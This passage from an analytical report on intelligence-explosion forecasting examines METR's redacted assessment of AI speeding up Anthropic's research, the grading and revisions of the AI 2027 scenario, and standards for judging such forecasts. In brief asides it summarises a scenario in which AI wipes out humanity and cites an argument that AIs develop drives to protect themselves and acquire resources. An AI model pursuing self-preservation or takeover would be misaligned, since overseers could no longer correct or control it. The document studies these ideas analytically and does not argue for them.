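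The polls, if accurate, are partly evidence against an intelligence explosion. If AI gave researchers little help before October 2025, and their effective effort has since risen twelvefold while progress has doubled, then each unit of effort now produces about a sixth of the progress it used to. The researchers may be duplicating each other's work, running out of easy ideas or waiting for computers, any of which would make a runaway acceleration harder to sustain. If the poll figures are too high, each unit of effort may be producing more progress than this, but AI is adding less effort.

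### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

Success rates on actual work are better evidence than opinions, and OpenAI and Google have begun to publish them. Naam used their figures to find the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that AI completes 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools.

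Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Part of the gap exists because METR's human times are for people new to a project, and an expert who knows the subject might take as little as a tenth as long. Correcting for a full tenfold difference reduces the gaps to factors of about 4 and 3.3, or roughly two doublings. If the time horizon doubled every four months in both settings, real work would then lag behind the benchmark by about eight months.

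Naam thinks the lag is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. But researchers choose which tasks to give their agents, and OpenAI has found that they are handing over longer and more complex ones. If people assign harder tasks whenever the models improve, the success rate at a given length can stay flat even though the models are getting better. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show a trend.

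AI that can reliably do only a quarter of an hour's work might still double the speed of research, because a person can save time with an unreliable assistant if its mistakes are quick to catch. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task and redoes it from scratch if the agent fails. Assume the agent has a 46% chance of success, the rate OpenAI reported for tasks of about that length. The table shows how the result depends on the time the researcher spends giving instructions and checking the work.

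| Time spent instructing and checking | Average total time | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.9 hours | 1.6 times |
| 1 hour | 2.6 hours | 1.15 times |
| 1.5 hours | 3.1 hours | slightly slower |

The same agent can therefore produce a large gain or a small loss, depending on how much supervision it needs. This could explain why developers lost time with AI in 2025 while Anthropic could gain time with it a year later. Supervision also limits the possible speedup. Even if the agent never failed, the researcher in the first row would still spend 15 minutes on each three-hour task, so the work could go at most 12 times as fast. A larger speedup would require less supervision, and an 80% success rate on 16-minute tasks is not a good reason to stop checking the agent's work.

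### A verdict without most of the evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to thezvi, the removed material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters most for predicting whether the acceleration will continue.

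McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and pointed to OpenAI's more detailed publications as a better standard. McCandlish's reason is plausible, but a company could also give it to hide weak evidence.

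thezvi took METR to be implying that the private case is stronger than the public one. It may be, but METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. A reader who can't see the evidence should not assume that it would settle the matter.

Readers cannot see the redacted evidence, so they have to rely on METR's verdict, and how much weight it deserves depends on how often METR would be wrong. Suppose a reader thinks METR would have reached the same verdict 20% of the time if AI were not the main cause of the acceleration. The verdict should then multiply the reader's odds that AI is the main cause by at most five, however strong the redacted evidence is. According to Infobae, METR has acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

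There are some reasons for that trust. METR took no payment, and its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. Anthropic's incentives are mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome news of rapid progress, but its chief executive had called on the industry to slow down. A second group of evaluators with the same access would help, especially if they analysed the data before seeing METR's conclusions.

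### Whether the speed-up will feed on itself

METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would stop further progress over the next 12 months, and it inferred a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It was not confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. OpenAI expects that hard-to-automate tasks could hold research back as they take up more of researchers' time, and that computing power could matter more as other obstacles shrink. Neither company has published data that would let outsiders estimate how well AI labour can replace experiments, which is the main unknown in the growth models.

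Taken together, several kinds of measurement make it hard to deny that AI now contributes more than trivially to its own improvement. Even a sceptic who accepts Naam's short task lengths has to explain why progress at Anthropic has sped up. METR, which had access to much of the relevant data, thought that AI caused most of the speedup, though staff, spending and catching up could explain some of it.

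METR's 1.9 compares the average rate of progress before October 2025 with the average rate since, so it describes one increase in speed. An explosion needs much more than that. A doubling over the past year is consistent with several paths. The rate could stay at twice its old level, in which case a decade would bring twenty years of progress at the old pace, which would be enormous but not a runaway process. It could keep doubling, to four and then eight times the old level, which would be much more dramatic. Or it could rise only to 2.5 and then 2.75 times the old level, which would mean the feedback is real but fading.

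Anthropic also kept adding computing power during the period METR measured. Training compute grew no faster than before, but a self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating without any such growth. Evidence for such a loop would be a second rise in the rate, proportionally at least as large as the first and larger than the growth in staff, chips and spending could explain. Both rises would have to be measured with the same index and the same choice of models.

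## AI 2027 as a forecast that can be scored

We learn more from METR's measurement if somebody predicted it beforehand. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, did this in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI speeds up AI research until it becomes superintelligent. The story contains enough numbers for 2025 and 2026 to compare it with what happened.

### The story and what its authors believed

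In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that are especially good at AI research. Coding becomes largely automated in early 2026, and the Chinese government responds by merging the country's AI projects. During 2027, OpenBrain goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence. The story then has two endings. In one, AI wipes out humanity around 2030. In the other, a few technology executives and government officials end up with most of the power.

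AI 2027 is a scenario by this report's definitions, but parts of it are forecasts because others can score them. For example, it predicts that the leading company's yearly revenue will reach $55 billion in 2026 and that AI will make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of that year.

*AI 2027* states in a footnote on its first page that its story showed "something like our mode" and that its authors' median dates were later. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* reproduces the footnote. The title still led many readers to think the authors were confident about 2027. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to an event before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029, and the forecaster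 thinks there is an 80% chance that the event will not happen in 2027.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had a median forecast of 2027 when the project began and 2028 by publication. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely single year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other authors had medians as late as the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning about a one in five chance that events would move at least that fast.

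Another co-author, Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group chose what it thought most likely on the main points, then added details it knew were individually unlikely. It is therefore fairer to judge the story by its speed and direction than by each detail.

### How the authors graded 2025

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) expresses progress on the scenario's numerical predictions as a pace. A pace of 100% means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 50% means half as fast.

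A simple way to calculate the pace of progress is to divide the predicted time for a change by the actual time. In AI 2027, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so the pace was about 33%. If a target has not been reached, one can compare the actual gain with the predicted gain. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, which was 19% of the predicted gain.

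Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging all 15 gave 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate the result. This gave 58% to 66%, and they reported roughly 65%.

OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on pace. METR's 80% time horizon was either on pace (104%) or well behind (66%), depending on which curve is used for comparison. There are two curves because the one AI 2027 originally published contained an error and did not match its underlying model.

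The AI Futures Project judged most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions to be on pace. As AI 2027 predicted, agents that could order food or add up expenses were unreliable and struggled to attract users, while coding agents began to change how programmers work. Some of these predictions were easy, and the project acknowledged that its description of how companies train models was already true when AI 2027 came out. AI 2027 also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the project estimated the real lead at no more than two months. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate, since it predicted that China would merge its AI projects, which had not happened by August.

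Kurzweil also graded himself, and his score was about twice what volunteers gave him. Lifland and Kokotajlo were more careful, publishing a spreadsheet of their quantitative predictions and outcomes and choosing the less favorable averaging method. An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found events only about a month behind the scenario, but it covered only the mid-2025 predictions, which its author called the easiest to verify.

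In July 2026 the authors raised their estimate to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of the increase may come from a change in which predictions they counted, rather than from faster progress. By August they had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where they had done badly, and the late-2025 computing figures, where they had mostly done well.

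The average also obscures AI's speed-up of research, the measure that matters most for an intelligence explosion. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the AI Futures Project's own estimate, this speed-up had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% average mainly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. The AI Futures Project replied that revenue had since risen above the level in the scenario. It also explained that its estimate of the speed-up for early 2025 had been too high because METR had not yet published the trial in which AI slowed developers down. It now thought the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for early 2025, though with a very wide margin of error.

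In AI 2027, the takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the story's pace, it would begin after 32 months and end after 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for this gave them mid-2028 to mid-2030. But this calculation changes the story's timing and not its events, so it assumes that the explosion will happen and estimates only when.

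### The model that could hardly avoid an early date

AI 2027 supported its story with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that could do the work of a company's whole coding staff far faster than people. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model.

The simpler version of the model extended METR's 80% time horizon until it reached the length that a superhuman coder would need. The authors gave about 40% of the probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time for infinitely many doublings is

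4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

On this curve the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. If a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, an AI that starts at 15 minutes reaches that in 37 months. An AI that starts at 15 billionths of a second, which is 60 billion times shorter, reaches it in 45 months. The date therefore depended on the assumed 10% and the first doubling time, and hardly at all on how capable AI already was.

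AI 2027 gave roughly another 40% probability to an exponential curve, but its model accelerated that curve too, to account for AI's help with research. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards, it implied that AI research was about 66% faster than in 2022. One of the modellers had estimated that AI's help had added only 3% to 30%. The accelerating curves also fitted METR's earlier data poorly. Other curves that titotal tried fitted well, but of two with three adjustable numbers each, one forecast an infinite horizon in 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

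*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* disagrees with most of these criticisms and denies that the model was "bad". The fuller reply, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, acknowledges some outright errors. Addressing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's estimates in the simpler version of the model.

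The authors also argued that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone, and compared their work to war games about Taiwan, which help people prepare without predicting exactly how a war would go. *The practical value of flawed models* likewise praises titotal's technical work but finds him too confident in his philosophical conclusions. These arguments are a good defence of building the model but a weaker defence of the dates, since a reader in April 2025 could not have known that corrections would soon move one of them by 27 months.

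The group replaced the model in December 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new one put full automation of coding about three to five years later, and better modelling changed the authors' views more than new evidence did. With Lifland's estimates and the accelerating curve, the predicted date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from expecting less help from AI before coding was fully automated. The old model had left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. The central question in the growth models is whether ideas get harder to find too quickly for AI to compensate, and the original forecast had in effect assumed that they do not.

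The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported the change as a delay from 2027 to the 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained that such articles misreported the group's views, in part by comparing its old mode with its new medians. Kokotajlo's date had moved less, from 2028 to around 2030.

### Three revisions in 2026

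The later forecasts concern two events. An automated coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher exists when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. A company could have an automated coder and still need people to choose which experiments to run, a skill called research taste.

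The table gives median dates for three of the authors.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 | – |
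| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited new METR data and a shorter doubling time. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He was revising his judgement of what the milestone requires rather than measuring progress. At a steady four months per doubling, that revision alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

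In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. For the coding forecast, they assumed that the excess speed-up, meaning the speed-up factor minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coders twice as fast, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. Going from an excess of 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The full model gave an earlier date because it also accounts for AI speeding up its own development.

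Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had supplied the estimates for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The ranges were still wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by 2070.

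### The under-4% surprise

The November revision came five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Using METR's figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speedup that large by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive.

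They also calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the original story. The 1.7 can represent a larger contribution than the story's factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026 because it applies to all progress, including the part that comes from buying more chips, whereas the 1.9 applied only to software research. If software research and buying more chips each supplied half of progress, AI would have to make software research 2.4 times as fast to produce an overall factor of 1.7.

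All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They reached these dates by several methods. In one, they kept only their model's simulated futures that matched the factor of 1.7, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the dates became later. Most of the simpler extrapolations fell between July 2027 and mid-2028.

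### Sound updating or a poor model

If the model is right, a forecaster should update by discarding the futures that conflict with new evidence. But an outcome to which a model gave less than a 4% chance is also evidence against that model. Suppose someone is 80% confident in a model that gave an event a 4% chance, and assigns the other 20% to the possibility that the model is wrong and the event was 30% likely. After the event, their confidence in the model should fall to about 35%. They should then give the filtered forecast less weight, because it comes from the same model.

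The measurement could also be wrong. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2, which would have surprised few people. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. When a noisy measurement conflicts with a reasonable expectation, the best estimate usually lies between them. Judging how far to move toward the measurement is harder because Anthropic has redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as calling for far more and better concrete evidence.

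Adding up the squared changes in a forecaster's probability gives a rough check on whether they change their mind too much. If they update correctly, the total, including the final change to 0 or 1 when the answer is known, will on average be p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 25%, cuts this to 10% after correcting a model, and then raises it to 55% after a new report. The squares add up to 0.0225 + 0.2025 = 0.225, which is more than the 0.19 expected for the whole period. A good forecaster can exceed the expected total once, but someone whose probabilities keep swinging this much is overreacting.

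The AI Futures Project has moved its dates back by years and then forward by years since the end of 2025. The direction of the November change makes sense if METR is even roughly right, but its size suggests that the model's August ranges were too narrow. The authors deserve credit for publishing probabilities that could embarrass them. They looked into why the model had failed but reached no strong conclusions, and until they find the cause there is little reason to trust the new dates much more than the old ones. thezvi still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

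### From early milestones to the final claim

Most of the predictions graded so far describe a period when people still did most AI research. A forecaster who expected a boom in AI but no explosion could have made many of them too. Suppose AI 2027's early successes were 90% likely if an explosion was coming and 60% likely if it was not. Someone who started with a 10% chance of an explosion should raise that to only about 14%.

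Two people can agree about every benchmark and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that a person may expect it to take longer because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. Grading their benchmark forecasts can't settle that disagreement.

A measure is more informative if AI 2027 predicts that it will rise at an increasing rate. The best example is how much AI speeds up research, but the authors estimated that this was far behind the scenario in February and five months ahead in November. Some of that change may be real and some may come from poor measurement, so the November estimate needs to be confirmed before it is given much weight.

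The time horizon offers another test. On a typical run of the original model that matches the story's speed, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. If Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 4 hours in the spring, the horizon would have to double about every seven weeks to reach that level on time. METR's fastest published estimate of the doubling time is 89 days, or nearly 13 weeks. Missing this target would count against the accelerating curve in a way that the 2025 scores could not. However, on the run of the newer model that the authors adjusted to match the same story, the horizon at the end of 2026 is about a year, so their two models imply very different targets.

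## Standards for telling a defensible forecast from speculation

AI 2027 gave dates for automated coding, described what would follow, and assumed that good ideas would not run out too quickly. If AI systems fall short of a predicted benchmark score, that counts against the dates but has little bearing on what would follow from automated coding. A reader therefore has to work out what kind of claim each part of a forecast makes before asking for evidence.

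### Types of prediction and the evidence they need

Armstrong and colleagues sorted predictions about AI into four types. A timeline is a predicted date for a milestone. A scenario is a claim that an outcome will follow if some condition holds. A plan is a claim that a method will work if somebody tries it, such as building AI by scanning and simulating a human brain. The last type, which they called "issues and metastatements", includes philosophical claims about what AI must be like or can never do.

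A forecast of an intelligence explosion usually mixes a timeline ("AI will do all AI research by 2030"), a scenario ("if it does, progress will accelerate"), a plan ("companies can get there by training models on research tasks") and a philosophical claim ("nothing prevents machines from far surpassing us").

Trends, base rates and the forecaster's record are all relevant to judging a timeline. A scenario claims that an outcome will follow if a condition holds, so it needs evidence for that link, and showing that the condition will soon hold does not support it. People can test a plan in stages. A philosophical claim depends on its argument, but it often implies a weaker claim that people can test empirically. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could never recognise the truth of a certain kind of statement about itself. Armstrong and colleagues derived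 from this the testable prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued that almost any AI would develop drives to protect itself and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues thought it nearly certain that an AI could develop such drives, but they needed several further assumptions to conclude that it very likely would. Arguments for an intelligence explosion often have the same weakness, in that they show one could happen without supporting the assumptions needed to show that it would.

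Experts are more reliable when cases repeat, feedback is quick, and the problem stays the same and can be divided into parts. Predicting when AI will arrive has almost none of these features, though a forecaster can divide the problem into parts. Experts often do better if they design a simple model and accept its answer than if they judge the answer directly.

Armstrong and colleagues also distinguished grind from insight. Grind is work that enough effort will finish, and managers are often good at estimating how long it will take, at least for projects they are not directly involved in. Insight is an idea nobody has had, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for more than 150 years. An engineer's estimate of when AI agents will handle week-long coding tasks therefore deserves more weight than the same engineer's estimate of when the agents will think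 of a new approach to machine learning.

### Eight standards

Enrico Fermi made an unusually good forecast of runaway growth in 1942. His team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a uranium pile in stages, and each time the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Yudkowsky recounts that before the last stage, Fermi said the neutron count would "climb and continue to climb". Fermi had stated both the condition and the outcome, and had calculated beforehand how much uranium the reaction needed. If he was wrong, the instruments would soon have shown it.

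Nobody understands AI research as well as Fermi understood uranium, so forecasts of an intelligence explosion will be less precise. Their authors should still:

1. name an outcome that people can check, and a date;
2. state the conditions;
3. give separate estimates for arrival, feedback and limits;
4. disclose their reference classes;
5. test their model on past data;
6. show how the result changes with the key assumptions;
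7. name early observations that would lower the probability;
8. use evidence that outsiders can check.

A forecast needs a checkable outcome, or both sides can claim to have been right. "AI progress will accelerate" is too vague. As Thorstad points out, exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms but not in percentage terms. A quantity that doubles every year gains more each year, but the gain is always 100%. Someone who predicted acceleration could claim success even if the present trend never changed.

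Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was vague. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a more definite reading in its post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, in which the AI could advance AI research without human help at least about as fast as people would. The AI Futures Project's definition of a superhuman AI researcher depends on a choice between human and AI researchers that no company will face, so a judge whom both sides accept in advance must decide whether the forecast came true.

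A forecast's conditions also need precise definitions. In their November 2026 forecast for the AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. They could define this by saying, for example, that the forecast no longer applies if any of three named companies stops training its best models for more than three months. Estimating the chance that the condition will hold also helps readers calculate an overall probability. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI researchers a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%.

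Estimating each claim separately stops confidence in one from spreading to the others. *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, begins its argument with the claim that AI can write short programs, which it calls "unassailably true". A reader can fully accept that claim and still doubt that better programs will lead to an intelligence explosion.

The choice of reference class can change a base rate more than tenfold, so forecasters should disclose the classes they rejected as well as the one they used. Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a historical pattern by imagining that events had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would survive. Hanson used the timing of earlier transformations, such as farming and industry, to predict the date and speed of the next one. That timing would have been different if the ancient Greeks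 had started an industrial revolution or if Europe had lacked coal, so Hanson's pattern may be partly an accident. Moore's law does better on this test, because it is hard to think of a plausible change that would have broken it while leaving modern civilisation intact.

A model can fit past data without having predicted anything. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to a law of acceleration for all technology, and later extended it to thought. According to Fisher and Severini, he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. To test such a law, forecasters have to fit it to the earlier data and check its predictions against the later data, as Nagy and colleagues did with technology costs, or publish predictions and wait for the outcomes.

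Readers also need to know which assumptions determine the answer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges "huge weaknesses" in using METR's time horizon to predict when coding will be automated. It is unclear how long a horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how strongly the trend will accelerate, which can lead to vastly different dates. However, changing a model's settings shows only whether its answer is stable. If every version leaves out diminishing returns, as the original AI 2027 model did, they can all give similar but wrong answers.

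A forecaster should be able to lose confidence in a forecast before its deadline passes. *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, another forum post, asked in 2011 when the continued absence of a takeoff should start to lower the estimate for the next ten years. A forecaster who assigns a probability to every period can calculate the answer. Suppose someone gives a takeoff 10% in the first decade, 25% in the second, 20% in the third, 10% in the fourth, and 35% for later or never. If nothing happens, they should raise their estimate for the next decade to 28% after ten years and 31% after twenty, then lower it to 22% after thirty.

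Measurements can show much sooner that a forecast may be wrong. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 could promise to lower their probability if METR's next assessment of Anthropic shows that the speed-up has not grown.

A forecaster's fame is easier to ignore when outsiders can check the evidence. Armstrong and colleagues recommend imagining that someone else made the prediction, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, and asking whether it is still convincing. This test works less well when the evidence is secret, as much of it is in METR's report on Anthropic. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* says that deciding how much of it to believe takes a lot of guesswork.

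### Two ways to get the multiplication wrong

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to the arrival of machines that can do AI research, 0.5 to strong feedback if they arrive, and 0.5 to a distant limit if both of those happen. The probability of an explosion is then

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2

A reader who skips this calculation may remember the 0.8, find the other two steps plausible, and conclude that an explosion is likely, although these figures make it four times as likely not to happen. A detailed story encourages this mistake, because each extra detail makes the events easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described.

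The estimates are rough. If arrival is anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, and feedback and limits are each anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the product ranges from 0.06 to 0.44. The calculation is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Between those two extremes, the estimates for arrival differ by a factor of only 1.3, while those for feedback and for limits each differ by a factor of 2.3, so two people that far apart should spend their time arguing about feedback and limits.

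The opposite error is to divide the event into many steps and multiply their probabilities as if the steps were independent. Ten steps at 80% each give about 11%, so this method can make almost anything look unlikely. People often estimate each step's probability as it looks today, without assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives each of six steps a 60% chance because AI research might be easy to automate, which would make each step 90% likely, or hard, which would make each step 30% likely, and the two cases seem equally likely. The chance that all six steps happen is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, or about 27%. Multiplying the six 60% estimates together gives 4.7%, which is too low because the steps aren't independent. If the first five happen, AI research is almost certainly easy to automate, so the chance of the sixth is about 90%.

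A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same result. In the example that gave 0.2, weak feedback rules out an explosion, but revenue from better AI might pay for enough new chips to produce one anyway. If the chance of that is 10% when the feedback is weak, the total rises to 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.05), or 0.24. A forecaster does better with a few steps that could each plausibly fail than with a long list that makes one scenario look impossible.

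### Four forecasts compared

The forecasts in the table differ in what they predict as well as in quality. Kurzweil forecast an AI able to pass as human by 2029 and, as Fisher and Severini report, a Singularity in the mid-2040s, which he called our "destiny". Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects rapid progress but no sudden explosion soon.

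| Standard | Good | Kurzweil | Lifland and colleagues | Naam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome and date | Machine by 2000, no date for the explosion | Clear for 2029, vague for the Singularity | 2027, but the outcome needs a judge | No explosion "anytime soon" |
| Conditions | An ultraintelligent machine exists | None for the Singularity | No substantial deliberate slowdown | No major breakthrough |
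| Separate estimates | "More probable than not" for the machine, certainty for the rest | One law covers everything | Separate forecasts for two levels of AI | Accepts arrival, doubts feedback |
| Reference class | None | Evolution and technology, treated as one trend | Relies mainly on trends and a model | Research with diminishing returns |
| Tested model | None | Did best on trends in computing | Gave under 4% to METR's result | Calculated from current data |
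| Key assumptions | Not varied | A new technology always takes over | Methods give February 2027 to mid-2028 | Loop must be 5 to 10 times stronger |
| Early observations | Only the missed deadline | Dated predictions, which he graded generously | Regular updates | An acceleration in AI progress |
| Open evidence | Public argument, few data | Public | Public model, partly redacted evidence | Mostly published data |

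Good's forecast does worst by these standards, though he called his paper speculative and wrote it when there was almost nothing to measure. Kurzweil's law is easy to inspect, but he applied it so widely that it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

Lifland and colleagues do best on stating conditions and comparing methods, but their headline is much stronger than their numbers. The headline is that the intelligence explosion looks set to happen in 2027 after all, while in the text they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They also wrote that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. A reader who sees only the headline misses both the probability and the condition, which is the slide from "if" to "then" that Nordmann criticised.

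Naam's forecast is weakest on the date, since "anytime soon" could mean two years or ten. He says that he could be wrong and that better data are needed. One of his arguments in September was that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up, so METR's November finding should have made him less confident. He has since argued that Anthropic was largely catching up with other companies. This may be right, but he should say what result would change his mind, as Lifland and colleagues should say what would make them push their date back.

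Counting how many standards each forecast meets would not show which is most likely to be right. After seeing how much better Dreyfus did than the Dartmouth proposal, Armstrong and colleagues concluded that tests like these are only weak evidence of accuracy. The tests are more useful for showing which step of a forecast was wrong once the results are in.

### Denials have to pass the same tests

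The claim that "there will be no intelligence explosion this century" needs a definition of an explosion as much as the opposite claim does, even though predicting that something won't happen often seems to require less proof. A sceptic could say, for example, that there is a 90% chance that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index will not rise by more than 30 points, about twice the recent pace, in any year before 2031. A rise of 25 points in one year would then be an early sign that the forecast might be wrong.

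A confident sceptic also has to say where the argument for an explosion fails. Someone who accepts the 0.8 for arrival but gives the explosion only a 1% chance needs the other two probabilities to multiply to 0.0125, or about 11% each if they are equal. The growth models and the mixed estimates of their parameters do not obviously support figures that low.

Fisher and Severini distinguish weak sceptics, who make long-range predictions but expect slower progress, from strong sceptics, who think nobody can usefully make such predictions. A strong sceptic can't consistently also predict that an explosion won't happen. The economist Daron Acemoglu was more careful and limited his analysis of AI's effects to the next ten years.

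Impossibility proofs need particular care because they can rule out less than they seem to. Bruce Edmonds showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. Armstrong and colleagues observe that this does not rule out superhuman AI, since a program could still outperform every human in every situation that humans will ever meet.

### Who has to prove what

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. He thinks they must show more than that sustained, very fast growth is physically possible, that the evidence does not rule it out, or that a few considerations suggest it. He notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and most advocates have faster growth in mind.

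The usual reply is that an intelligence explosion would only continue existing trends. *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts about 60% odds on economic growth well above 10% a year, and perhaps above 100%, because such growth would follow if the trends driving AI continued at roughly their current rates. On this view, sceptics are the ones predicting a break in those trends, so they should explain what will cause it.

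Both sides of the debate over an intelligence explosion are extending a trend, but not the same one. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for decades, while AI capability has grown far faster. If rapid AI progress would push economic growth above 10% a year, the two trends can't both continue, and neither side can show which one will by calling its own the default.

Thorstad is right that a claim with a low prior needs strong evidence before anyone should believe it. A tenfold speed-up of AI research for two years is a much less extraordinary claim than growth over many orders of magnitude, so it needs less evidence.

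A court must reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor, so it needs a burden of proof. A forecaster can state a probability instead. Raising the probability of an intelligence explosion from 1% to 50% requires evidence that is 99 times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. Raising it from 1% to 10% requires evidence that is only 11 times as likely. A government might want to act on a 10% chance, even though that is far too low to justify believing an explosion is coming.

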